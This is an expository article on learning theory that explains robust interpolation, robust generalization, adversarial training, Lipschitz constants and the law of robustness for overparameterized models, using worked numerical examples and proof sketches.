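# Robust interpolation and robust generalization in overparameterized models

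## Background: models that fit every training point, and worst-case changes to inputs

Robust interpolation and robust generalization describe how a machine-learning model handles small changes to its input that are chosen to do as much damage as possible. A model interpolates robustly if it fits its training examples even under such changes, and it generalizes robustly if the changes do little harm on inputs it wasn't trained on. The difference matters most for overparameterized models, which have more adjustable numbers than training examples and can usually fit any labels on those examples, right or wrong. Neural networks for image recognition are often overparameterized.

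### Training error, test error and noise

Supervised learning starts from n examples, each consisting of an input x and its correct answer, the label y. An input is a list of d numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, n is 60,000, d is 784 (one brightness value for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image), and the label is the digit. A model is a function f with p parameters, which a training algorithm adjusts until f(x) is close to y on the examples. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights that connect layers of simple units. A loss measures how far off a prediction is. It is usually the squared difference (f(x) − y)² when labels are numerical, and 1 for a wrong answer or 0 for a right one when they are classes. Training error is the average loss over the n examples. Test error, which is what users of the model care about, is the expected loss on a new example from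 the same source.

Label noise covers both mistaken labels and labels that the input doesn't fully determine. For numerical labels, the noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input, and no predictor has a lower expected squared error. A model's average squared error on its n training examples can be below σ², but only if the model fits some of their noise. Interpolation is the extreme case, where f(x) = y on every training example, including the mislabeled ones.

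A network needs surprisingly few parameters to interpolate its training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can match any labels on n inputs of dimension d, which is about 121,000 parameters for MNIST. They also showed that ordinary training can fit random labels. They randomized all the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and trained a standard network of about 1.65 million parameters with its usual settings. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, which is about chance. With the true labels and no regularization (techniques that limit overfitting), the same network reached 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images.

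### Perfect fits that predict well

Those results posed a problem for classical statistics. If a family of functions is too inflexible to fit every quirk of a sample, a low training error is evidence of a low test error. But if the family can fit random labels, the training error is zero whether or not there was anything to learn, so it tells us nothing about the test error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that noise makes the problem worse. Suppose the labels are noisy enough that even the best possible classifier errs on 10% of fresh examples. An interpolating classifier errs on none of its training examples, so its test error exceeds its training error by at least ten percentage points, however large n is, and no theorem can guarantee that the two are close. This argument doesn't show how much worse than 10% the interpolating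 classifier does, but the usual expectation was that it would do much worse. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

Belkin and colleagues then showed that the textbook curve is only the left half of a longer one, which they named double descent. In one experiment they fitted 10,000 MNIST images with a two-layer network whose first layer was random and fixed, which let them set p freely. As p grew, test error fell and then rose to a peak at p = n, where the model could only just fit the data and was useless as a classifier. Past the peak, test error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. Their explanation is that at p = n essentially one setting of the parameters fits the data, however irregular the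 resulting function, while a larger model has many that fit, and their procedure chose the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smoother. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape in several kinds of deep network, most strongly with label noise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces double descent back to at least 1989 and reproduces it in a linear model. It may also matter less in practice than these results suggest, because the usual regularization should remove the peak and studies of how language models scale generally show none, as Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports rigorous derivations for linear and similarly simple models,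 but no complete theory.

In benign overfitting, which can occur at the far right of that curve, a model fits noisy labels exactly or nearly so, and its ordinary test error still comes close to the best possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this occurs for the interpolating linear function whose coefficients are smallest in Euclidean length. Gradient descent, the standard training method, arrives at this function if it starts from zero. Suppose the inputs vary a lot along k directions and very slightly, by equal amounts, along m others. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds σ²(k/n + n/m) to the expected squared error. With n = 1,000, k = 10 and m = 100,000, that is 2% of σ². The fitted noise is spread so thinly across the m low-variance directions that it barely affects predictions on new inputs. This works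 only if p is far larger than n. With p = n and equal variation in every direction, the added error is at least a constant fraction of σ². The total variance divided by the variance along the direction that varies most must also be small compared with n, or the fit can lose too much of the signal.

Neither finding is guaranteed to hold for every model. When Zhang and colleagues randomized a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, their networks still fit every label, but test error rose steadily to 90%. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether overfitting is harmless can depend on the distribution of the inputs, even for well-studied ways of choosing among the interpolating functions. Overfitting also harms diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes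 models that reproduce their training data instead of producing anything new. Test error is also an average, so rare inputs on which a model fails barely affect it, but an adversary can search for those inputs.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such examples for deep networks by searching for the smallest change to an image that would produce a different label. One of their MNIST networks made no errors on the training images and erred on 1.64% of the test images. Changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise five times as large caused errors on only 5% of them. So a network can fit every training point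 and still misclassify all of them after small changes. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with other settings, or networks trained on a different half of the data, and Szegedy and colleagues concluded that overfitting to one sample could not be the whole cause.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear functions, rather than to contorted ones. A linear function multiplies each of the d input coordinates by a weight and adds the results, so many small changes can add up to a large one. If d = 784 and every weight has size 0.05, shifting each coordinate by 0.1 in the direction that raises the sum increases the output by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 3.9. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the output typically changes by about 0.14.

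What counts as "slightly" depends on a perturbation radius r and a norm, which measures the length of a change. The adversary may move the input anywhere within distance r of its original position, a region called the perturbation ball. In the ℓ∞ norm, the length of a change is the largest change to any one coordinate, so the adversary may alter every pixel by up to r. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. Altering all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of length 0.1 in ℓ∞ but 2.8 in ℓ2. The ratio between the two lengths is √d for this change, so it grows with the dimension d. Much of the theory uses ℓ2, while well-known experiments use ℓ∞, so their values of r are not directly comparable.

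### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as one optimization problem inside another. Write θ for the p parameters and δ for the change to an input. On n training examples, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ \mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

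The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the change within the ball that raises each example's loss the most. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked examples instead of the originals.

For a deep network, the inner problem cannot realistically be solved exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the ball, takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to the ball whenever a step leads outside it. From 100,000 random starting points around the same image, the attack ended at very similar losses, which suggests, but does not prove, that attacks of this type cannot raise the loss much further. A better attack might succeed where this one fails, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. In 2017, their best networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST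 and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Double descent also occurs in adversarial training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the test error of adversarially trained networks under attack has a marked peak as the networks grow, even with clean labels.

### The Lipschitz constant

Theorists often prefer one number for the whole function to a search of every ball. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over all pairs of inputs:

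$$L=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

If f has Lipschitz constant L = 2 and inputs can move by at most r = 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2. If the sign of f determines the predicted class and f(x) = 0.5, the prediction is therefore the same throughout the ball of radius r around x. Fitting the training points can force L to be larger. For example, if f equals +1 and −1 at two inputs 0.5 apart, L must be at least 4.

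A small L therefore guarantees that the function is stable, but this is useful only if the function also fits the data, since a constant function has L = 0. A large L does not prove that the function is unstable near likely inputs, because a single steep spot far from them can make L large.

### Two lines of theory that seem to disagree

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that, for a broad class of data, fitting n noisily labeled points in d dimensions with a small Lipschitz constant takes on the order of nd parameters, about d times as many as fitting them without that constraint. This suggests that robust models have to be very large. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derived the exact test error under attack for one family of adversarially trained models and found that extra parameters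 can increase it. They noted that earlier work already contained "conflicting messages" about whether size helps.

The two lines of work conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem relates p to training error and the Lipschitz constant. It covers every function of a given size that fits the data, regardless of how it was found, and does not address error on fresh inputs. Hassani and Javanmard compute the expected error on fresh inputs under attack for the particular function that adversarial training produces, which need not interpolate. They suspect that it may be better if it doesn't, since a small model that misses some of the training labels can still have a small Lipschitz constant. So a smooth perfect fit can require many parameters even if a model with many parameters does badly under attack on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke call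 the relation of training error and the Lipschitz constant to test error under attack "a fantastic open problem".

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) examines whether interpolation itself contributes to models' fragility under attack. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes the persistent problem that a trained model's error under attack can be low on the training points but still high on new ones.

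## The two questions defined, and why neither answer implies the other

A model's robustness on its training points and its robustness on new inputs are averages of the same loss over different points. It is fairly easy to construct a function with either kind of robustness but not the other.

### The errors and the Lipschitz constant

For a model f, a perturbation radius r and squared loss, there are four errors to keep apart:

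$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{training error} &= \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\\
\text{robust training error} &= \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\big(f(x_i+\delta)-y_i\big)^2\\
\text{test error} &= \mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x)-y\big)^2\\
\text{robust test error} &= \mathbb{E}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2
\end{aligned}
$$

Here (x, y) is a new example from the same source as the training data, and 𝔼 averages over such examples. The adversary can choose δ = 0, so the robust error is at least as large as the ordinary error on the same points. Both test errors are at least the noise level σ², but a model that fits the noise can reduce both training errors to zero. The robust generalization gap is the robust test error minus the robust training error.

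For classification with labels +1 and −1, the loss instead counts the cases where f(x + δ) has the wrong sign. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) defines both robust errors this way. The robust training error is the share of training points whose ball contains a misclassified point, and the robust test error is the probability that a fresh input's ball contains one.

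Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, distinguish two properties of a classifier. It is robust at x if its prediction is the same throughout the ball around x, and astute at x if that prediction is also correct. A classifier that labels every photograph "cat" is robust everywhere but astute only on photographs of cats. Robust test error is the probability that the classifier is not astute at a fresh input, so it counts both wrong predictions and correct ones that change within the ball.

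Noisy labels add a further choice. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, compare the attacked prediction with f\*(x), the average label at x, instead of with the noisy label y. This suits an adversary who has to choose δ without seeing the label. If A is the expected worst-case squared error against f\*(x), then

$$A+\sigma^2\ \le\ \text{robust test error}\ \le\ \big(\sqrt{A}+\sigma\big)^2.$$

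The lower bound holds because an adversary who sees the label can ignore it, and the upper bound follows from the triangle inequality. So A can approach zero while the robust test error stays above σ², and a model that looks poor by one measure may be close to the best possible by the other.

The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, and its definition involves no labels, radius or data distribution. According to *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, work on Lipschitz constants uses them as a proxy for robustness. The proxy needs some care for classifiers because, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness*, one can rescale the score f behind a classifier without changing its predictions. Dividing f by 100 divides L by 100, but every sign stays the same and every adversarial example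 still works. Robustness depends on the size of f(x) relative to L, because the sign of f cannot change at any point closer to x than |f(x)|/L. Requiring f to equal +1 or −1 at the training points fixes the scale there.

### Two meanings of robust interpolation

The literature uses "robust interpolation" for two different things. One is Lipschitz interpolation, fitting the training labels with a function whose Lipschitz constant L is small. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) uses the phrase in this sense. The other is robust memorization, which Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study in *The Cost of Robustness*. It requires f to equal the label y_i at every point of the ball around x_i, but does not limit how steep f is between the balls.

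Robust memorization is possible only if r is less than half the smallest distance between two differently labelled training points. With a larger r, the balls around two such points overlap, and f would need two values at the same point. At exactly half, the balls touch, and no continuous function can match both labels. Only the ratio of r to this half-distance matters, because stretching all the inputs by a factor c and dividing the network's first-layer weights by c gives a network of the same size that memorizes the stretched data at radius cr.

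Robust interpolation is generally possible on popular image datasets at the usual attack sizes. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled training images. In CIFAR-10 it was 0.212, so r must be below 0.106, and experiments typically use 0.031. In MNIST it was 0.737, and experiments typically use an r of 0.1. There were a few exceptions, including an image that appears twice with different labels in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. No function can fit both copies.

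A Lipschitz fit gives robust memorization of the predicted class. If f has Lipschitz constant L and equals the label, +1 or −1, at each training point, then it changes by at most Lr within distance r of that point, so its sign stays correct at every distance below 1/L. Yang and colleagues prove a local version that requires this smoothness only near the points in question. Doubling f and cutting off its values at +1 and −1 meets Kim and colleagues' stricter requirement that the function equal the label exactly. The resulting function equals the label within distance 1/(2L) of each training point and has Lipschitz constant at most 2L.

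In the other direction, robust memorization shows that a smooth fit exists, but the memorizing function itself may not be smooth. Take two training points on a line, at −1 and +1, with labels −1 and +1. The function 1000x, cut off at −1 and +1, has the right value throughout a ball of radius 0.999 around each point, but L = 1,000. The function f(x) = x fits the same two points with L = 1. For any training set in which differently labelled points lie at least 2r apart, a similarly smooth fit comes from a formula of Yang and colleagues. Write T⁺ and T⁻ for the training inputs with labels +1 and −1, and set

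$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,T^-)-\mathrm{dist}(x,T^+)}{2r}.$$

Moving a point changes its distance to each set by at most the length of the move, so L is at most 1/r. At a point of T⁺, the distance to T⁺ is zero and the distance to T⁻ is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. At a point of T⁻, f is at most −1. Clipping f to [−1, 1] makes the fit exact without increasing L.

Separation of the training points is a weaker condition than separation of the distribution they come from. A finite set of well-spaced inputs is separated even if its labels are random, and a smooth function can fit it. But if the same input can occur with either label, no classifier has zero test error, robust or ordinary.

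### A robust interpolator that has learned nothing

Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that fits its training points smoothly and is useless nearly everywhere else. They introduced it for another purpose, which was to show that about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit. Draw n inputs at random from the unit sphere in d dimensions, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin, and give them any labels between −1 and 1. Choose a function g that falls from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1 and stays at 0 from there on, and let

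$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(\|x-x_i\|\big)\,y_i.$$

Each training point contributes a bump of height y_i centred on that point. Specifying f requires the d coordinates and the label of each of the n training points, so f has n(d + 1) parameters. With d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, that is 10,010,000 parameters, or about a thousand per training example.

The example relies on random points on a high-dimensional sphere usually being far apart. For two points on the unit sphere, ‖x − x′‖² = 2 − 2⟨x, x′⟩, where ⟨x, x′⟩ is their inner product. In 1,000 dimensions, the inner product of two random points has a typical size of about 0.03, so most pairs are about √2, or 1.41, apart. Two points within distance 1 must have an inner product of at least 1/2, about 16 times the typical size. The probability of this is at most e^(−d/8) = e^(−125), or about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. A bound in the lecture notes *High-Dimensional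 Measures and Geometry* (Andrews, 2010) gives a smaller figure, about e^(−137). Even with about 50 million pairs in the training set, the chance that any pair is this close is below 10⁻⁴⁶.

At x_i, every bump except the one centred there is zero, so f(x_i) = y_i. Bubeck and Sellke point out that such a fit also has a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. The constant is easiest to compute with narrower bumps, because bumps of radius 1 can overlap when their centres are 1.41 apart. If g instead falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/2, the bumps do not overlap, and with labels of +1 and −1 the Lipschitz constant is exactly 2. At r = 0.1, f changes by at most 0.2 from the centre of each ball, so the robust training error is 0.2² = 0.04. This makes f a Lipschitz interpolator. As a classifier, it also robustly memorizes the data, because its sign is correct at every distance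 below 1/2 from each training point.

A fresh point from the sphere lies within distance 1 of a given training point with probability at most e^(−125), and within distance 1 of any of the 10,000 with probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. The function f is 0 everywhere else. Suppose that every label, training and fresh, is +1. Then f fits all 10,000 examples but predicts 0 for practically every new input, so its test error is 1. The constant function f(x) = 1 would have made no errors, with one parameter and L = 0. Fixing the bump function with more data would take an impractical amount, since the bumps cannot cover the sphere with fewer than e^(125) training points.

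With the narrower bumps, f is 0 throughout the ball of radius 0.1 around nearly every fresh input. This value is wrong even without an adversary, so the robust test error is also 1.

Giving every input the same label may look like a cheap trick, but it answers an objection. The sphere satisfies isoperimetry, the property that every Lipschitz function is nearly constant on it with high probability. In Bubeck and Sellke's definition, there is a constant c for the distribution such that

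$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0. With c = 1, L = 2 and d = 1,000, a fresh point gives a value more than 0.5 away from the average with probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ at most. If half the inputs had the label +1 and half −1, no function this smooth could predict the labels of fresh points, and it would be unfair to blame the bumps. With identical labels, a smooth and accurate function exists, and the sum of bumps still isn't one.

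The example also has roughly as many parameters as a smooth fit to noisy labels requires. According to Peter's (2026) summary of the lower bound in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, fitting below the noise level requires L to be at least of order √(nd/p). A model can therefore be large enough for a smooth fit, and as smooth as the bound permits at that size, without having learned anything about new inputs.

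### Accurate on new inputs, but only without an adversary

The bumps fail because their ordinary test error is high. But robust memorization does not guarantee robust generalization even when ordinary accuracy is high, as a construction in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) shows. Each input has d coordinates. All but the last are +1 or −1 at random, and the label is a fixed function of them, chosen from all possible functions. The last coordinate equals the label times a small number s. For n = 10,000 training examples, the paper uses d = 21, so the first 20 coordinates have 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations, and the training set contains fewer than 1% of them.

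One classifier checks the signs of the first 20 coordinates. If they match a training example, it returns that example's label, and otherwise it returns the sign of the last coordinate. Its ordinary test error is zero. Its robust training error is also zero against changes shorter than 1, because such changes cannot flip the sign of a coordinate of size 1. But its robust test error is above 99%, because on more than 99% of fresh inputs the adversary can cause an error by pushing the last coordinate past zero, which takes a change barely longer than s.

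The fixed function applied to the signs of the first 20 coordinates is a robust classifier for this problem, since it withstands every change shorter than 1 on all inputs. But Prach and Lampert prove that any learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the possible functions, because the training labels carry no information about the sign combinations it hasn't seen. They also report a milder version of this difficulty on real images. Networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 could fit the training images robustly, and other networks classified new images well, but robust accuracy on new images remained hard to achieve.

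### Robust on new inputs without fitting the labels

Low robust test error does not require interpolation either. For a simple example, suppose x is a single number with label y = f\*(x) + ξ, where f\*(x) = x is the true function and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance σ² = 0.25. If the model is f\* itself, its training error is about 0.25, so it does not interpolate. An adversary with r = 0.01 can move its output by 0.01, which raises the expected squared error from 0.25 to about 0.258. This is close to the best possible, since no predictor could get below 0.25 even without an adversary.

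Of course, a learner isn't given the true function. Peng and Yang show that one can estimate it from noisy data well enough for the same conclusion to hold. Their estimator divides the input space into small cells and fits a polynomial to the data near each cell, so that the noise in neighbouring labels partly cancels. They consider inputs spread fairly evenly over the unit cube, and use a number β to measure the smoothness of f\*, with β = 1 for a function of bounded slope. Up to constant factors, the worst-case error against the true function is then

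$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

and no estimator can improve on this rate over all functions of that smoothness. The second term is the usual cost of estimating f\* from n noisy examples, and the first is the cost of the attack. With β = 1, d = 2 and n = 10,000, the formula is r² + 0.01. An attack of r = 0.05 adds 0.0025, and the attack becomes the larger part only when r exceeds 0.1. Peng and Yang widen the region over which the estimator averages when the attack is strong.

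An estimator this close to f\* has a training error near σ² because it does not fit the noise in the training labels. In the same setting, an interpolating model can do much worse, because the adversary can move a new input onto a nearby training point, where the model must output that point's noisy label.

### What a small Lipschitz constant adds

These examples fit together once one knows how L enters the robust test error. Take a fresh example (x, y) and a change δ no longer than r. The output moves by at most Lr, so

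$$|f(x+\delta)-y|\ \le\ |f(x)-y|+Lr.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on δ, so it also covers the worst δ in the ball. Squaring and averaging over fresh examples gives

$$\text{robust test error}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big(f(x)-y\big)^2+2Lr\,\mathbb{E}|f(x)-y|+L^2r^2.$$

The average size of an error is at most the square root of the average squared error, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Substituting this and collecting the terms gives

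$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \text{robust test error}\ \le\ \Big(\sqrt{\text{test error}}+Lr\Big)^2.$$

*Does Order Matter* proves the upper bound for training points, and the steps are the same for fresh ones.

Suppose L = 2 and r = 0.05, so Lr = 0.1. If the ordinary test error is 0.04, the robust test error is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. If the ordinary test error is 1, the robust test error lies between 1 and 1.21. A small Lipschitz constant keeps the robust test error close to the ordinary one, so it helps on unseen inputs only if the ordinary test error is already low. This is why smoothness did not help with the bumps. Prach and Lampert's data pose the opposite problem. If a score takes the values +1 and −1 on either side of a gap of width 2s, its L is at least 1/s, and the upper bound guarantees nothing useful once r reaches s.

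The same reasoning works for classification. If f(x) is less than 1 − Lr from the label, the adversary cannot change its sign. The probability of a miss of 1 − Lr or more is at most the test error divided by (1 − Lr)². With a test error of 0.04 and Lr = 0.1, at most about 5% of fresh inputs are open to attack. Both arguments require f to be smooth only within r of the inputs that occur.

Interpolation makes the ordinary training error zero, so the robust training error of an L-Lipschitz interpolator is at most L²r². The robust test error is at least σ². *Does Order Matter* combines these bounds to show that the robust generalization gap is at least σ² − L²r². With σ² = 0.25, L = 2 and r = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. Making f smoother raises this lower bound because it lowers the bound on robust training error without changing the bound on robust test error, so a large gap does not prove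 that the model is fragile.

Smooth fitting and robust generalization can also occur together. Suppose T⁺ and T⁻ in Yang and colleagues' distance formula are replaced with the sets of all possible inputs of each class, and these sets are at least 2r apart. The Lipschitz constant is still at most 1/r, but the sign is now correct around every possible input, including those the learner has never seen. Li and colleagues also prove a version of this result, and add that it doesn't establish whether a network of reasonable size can represent such a function. A learner can measure distances only from the training points. The two versions of the formula agree in the limit of infinite data, but 10,000 points on the 1,000-dimensional sphere are very far from that limit.

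Bubeck and Sellke say it is an open problem how training error, Lipschitz constant and robust test error interact in general. To compare their theorem with the robust test errors that Mądry and colleagues measured, they assume that a small robust test error should imply a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant, and they call the comparison highly speculative. The assumption is reasonable for clean images but does not hold in general. With noisy labels, the true function can be nearly as robust as possible while its training error stays at σ². A large Lipschitz constant may also come only from a steep region far from the data. Li and colleagues object that this line of work ignores robust generalization, and *Does Order Matter* attempts to connect robust interpolation with robust generalization. The inequality above covers models that are both smooth and accurate on new inputs,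 but it leaves open when a model that fits its training data smoothly will also be accurate on new inputs.

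## How many parameters a smooth fit to noisy data needs

The sum of bumps shows that about nd parameters are enough to fit any labels smoothly, but not that a smooth fit needs that many. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured that it does for two-layer networks. Such a network feeds weighted sums of the input coordinates through k simple units, called neurons, and adds up their outputs with further weights. The conjecture is that any two-layer network that fits n points of a typical dataset has a Lipschitz constant L of at least order √(n/k), so a smooth fit would need about one neuron per data point. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) notes that about n/d neurons are enough if the fit doesn't have to be smooth.

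Each neuron has about d weights, so k neurons have p ≈ kd parameters, and √(n/k) becomes √(nd/p). Under the conjecture, a smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, while an arbitrary fit needs about n. Bubeck and Sellke proved this relation, now known as the law of robustness, for a much wider range of models.

### What the law states

Suppose that the labels lie between −1 and 1, that the noise level σ² is positive, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Take any family of functions with p adjustable parameters of bounded size. With high probability over the draw of the training data, every function f in the family satisfies

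$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the sign ≳ hides a constant and logarithmic factors. The margin ε measures how far the training error falls below the noise level. It is at most σ², which corresponds to an exact fit.

The full theorem replaces p with p·log(1 + 60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ). Here W is the diameter of the region of allowed parameters, J is the largest change in output per unit change in the parameters, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For a network with D layers, J can grow like the weights raised to the power D, so its logarithm contributes a factor of D and the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)). Bubeck and Sellke remove most of this dependence on depth for networks in which the product of the layers' norms stays moderate.

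A weight that a network reuses in many places, as in convolutional networks for images, counts as one parameter in p. If at most s of the p parameters are nonzero, the theorem holds with about s·log p in place of p. Training a huge network and then distilling it into a small one therefore gains only a logarithmic factor, unless the original network was exponentially large.

As a rough example, we can apply the formula to the dimensions of MNIST, n = 60,000 and d = 784, ignoring ε/σ, the constants and the logarithms.

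| Parameters p | Parameters per example | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 17 | 6.9 |
| 47,000,000 | 784 | 1 |

The theory scales inputs to have length about 1. If a function fits labels of +1 and −1 with Lipschitz constant L = 28, that constant guarantees an unchanged predicted class only for input changes shorter than 1/28, or about 0.036. With L = 6.9, this distance is about 0.15.

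The table ignores the theorem's constants, which make a large difference. Peter gives a version of the theorem with explicit constants, in which the right-hand side is divided by 512. For p = 60,000 and the largest possible margin, that version requires L to be at least about 0.03. Comparing two training points already gives a stronger bound, because points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart, so any function that equals +1 at one and −1 at another has L ≥ 1. The theorem establishes how L scales with n, d and p, and the table is based on that scaling. Peter does not claim that the constants are the best possible.

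### Why few smooth functions can fit noise

The proof has three steps. The first shows that a model can get below the noise level only by matching the noise. Let f\*(x) be the average label at x, as before, and let z_i = y_i − f\*(x_i) be the noise in the i-th label. Expanding the square gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2=\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2-\frac2n\sum_i z_i\big(f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big)+\frac1n\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big)^2.$$

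The first term on the right is close to σ² when n is large, and the last term is never negative. So the left side can be as low as σ² − ε only if the middle term pulls it down, which requires the average of z_i(f(x_i) − f\*(x_i)) to be at least about ε/2. The true function f\* doesn't depend on the noise in this particular sample, so the average of z_i f\*(x_i) is close to zero. The correlation has to come from f. After allowing for random deviations in the other terms, Bubeck and Sellke conclude that

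$$\frac1n\sum_i z_i f(x_i)\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{4}.$$

The second step asks how likely this is for one function f that somebody picked before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, f(x_i) usually lies within about L/√d of the average value of f. The product of this small deviation with the noise z_i has mean zero and a typical size of σL/√d. Averaging n independent products divides the typical size by √n, which leaves σL/√(nd). To reach ε/4, the average has to be larger than its typical size by a factor of order ε√(nd)/(σL), and the probability of that is at most about

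$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2\,nd}{C\sigma^2L^2}\right)$$

for some constant C. (The average value of f also multiplies the noise, but this contributes at most the average of the z_i, which is tiny for every f at once.)

The same argument is more direct with random labels of +1 and −1. An exact fit has to equal +1 at about half the training points and −1 at the other half. By isoperimetry, there is at least one of these two values that a smooth function takes at a random point with probability at most about e^(−d/L²). An exact fit requires that value at about n/2 independent points, so the probability that the function fits the data is at most about e^(−nd/L²). Both bounds hold up to constants in the exponent.

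The third step moves from one function to the whole family. If the family had N members, the probability that any of them fits would be at most N times the probability for one. A family with continuous parameters has infinitely many members, so the proof replaces it with a finite grid, called a net. The net is fine enough that every function of Lipschitz constant at most L in the family differs from some function in the net by at most ε/8 at every input. If the original function fits with margin ε, its neighbour in the net fits with margin at least ε/2, so it is enough to rule out the functions in the net. A grid in p dimensions with a fixed number of points per direction has that number to the power p, or about e^p functions if we ignore the logarithmic factor. The probability that some smooth function in the family fits is then at most about

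$$\exp\!\left(p-\frac{\varepsilon^2\,nd}{C\sigma^2L^2}\right),$$

which is negligible unless L is at least of order (ε/σ)√(nd/p).

With the numbers from the table and ε = σ = 1, a single function with L = 1 fits the data with probability about e^(−47,000,000). A family with a million parameters gives about e^(1,000,000) functions to try, far too few for any of them to be likely to fit. This argument stops ruling out a fit only when L can be as large as 6.9, which raises the probability for each function to about e^(−1,000,000).

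### Bumps in fewer dimensions

The bump construction matches the lower bound at p ≈ nd, where both allow a constant L. Bubeck and Sellke make a small change to match it for smaller p as well. They first project every input onto a fixed subspace with p/n dimensions. This saves parameters because most of the original ones store the centres of the bumps. After the projection, each centre takes only p/n numbers, so the centres take p in total.

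This saving makes the fit steeper because projected points lie closer together. A random unit vector in d dimensions has coordinates of typical size 1/√d, so keeping p/n of them leaves a vector of length about √(p/(nd)). Distances between points shrink by the same factor. To avoid overlapping, the bumps must be narrower by this factor, but they must still rise to the same height, so they become steeper by a factor of √(nd/p). The projection itself adds no steepness because it never moves two points further apart.

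For example, projecting 60,000 inputs from 784 dimensions to 100 reduces the number of parameters from 47 million to about 6 million, but it also reduces typical distances between inputs from 1.41 to about 0.5 and raises L by a factor of √7.84 = 2.8.

This works as long as p/n is at least of order log n. With fewer dimensions than that, some of the n points would probably land too close together. Little of the relevant range lies below this limit, because Peter proves that fitting the labels below the noise level by ε takes at least about nε² parameters, up to logarithms, however steep the function is. The law √(nd/p) is therefore tight, up to constants and logarithms, over nearly the whole range from models that can barely fit the data to models that can fit it smoothly.

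### How much noise there has to be

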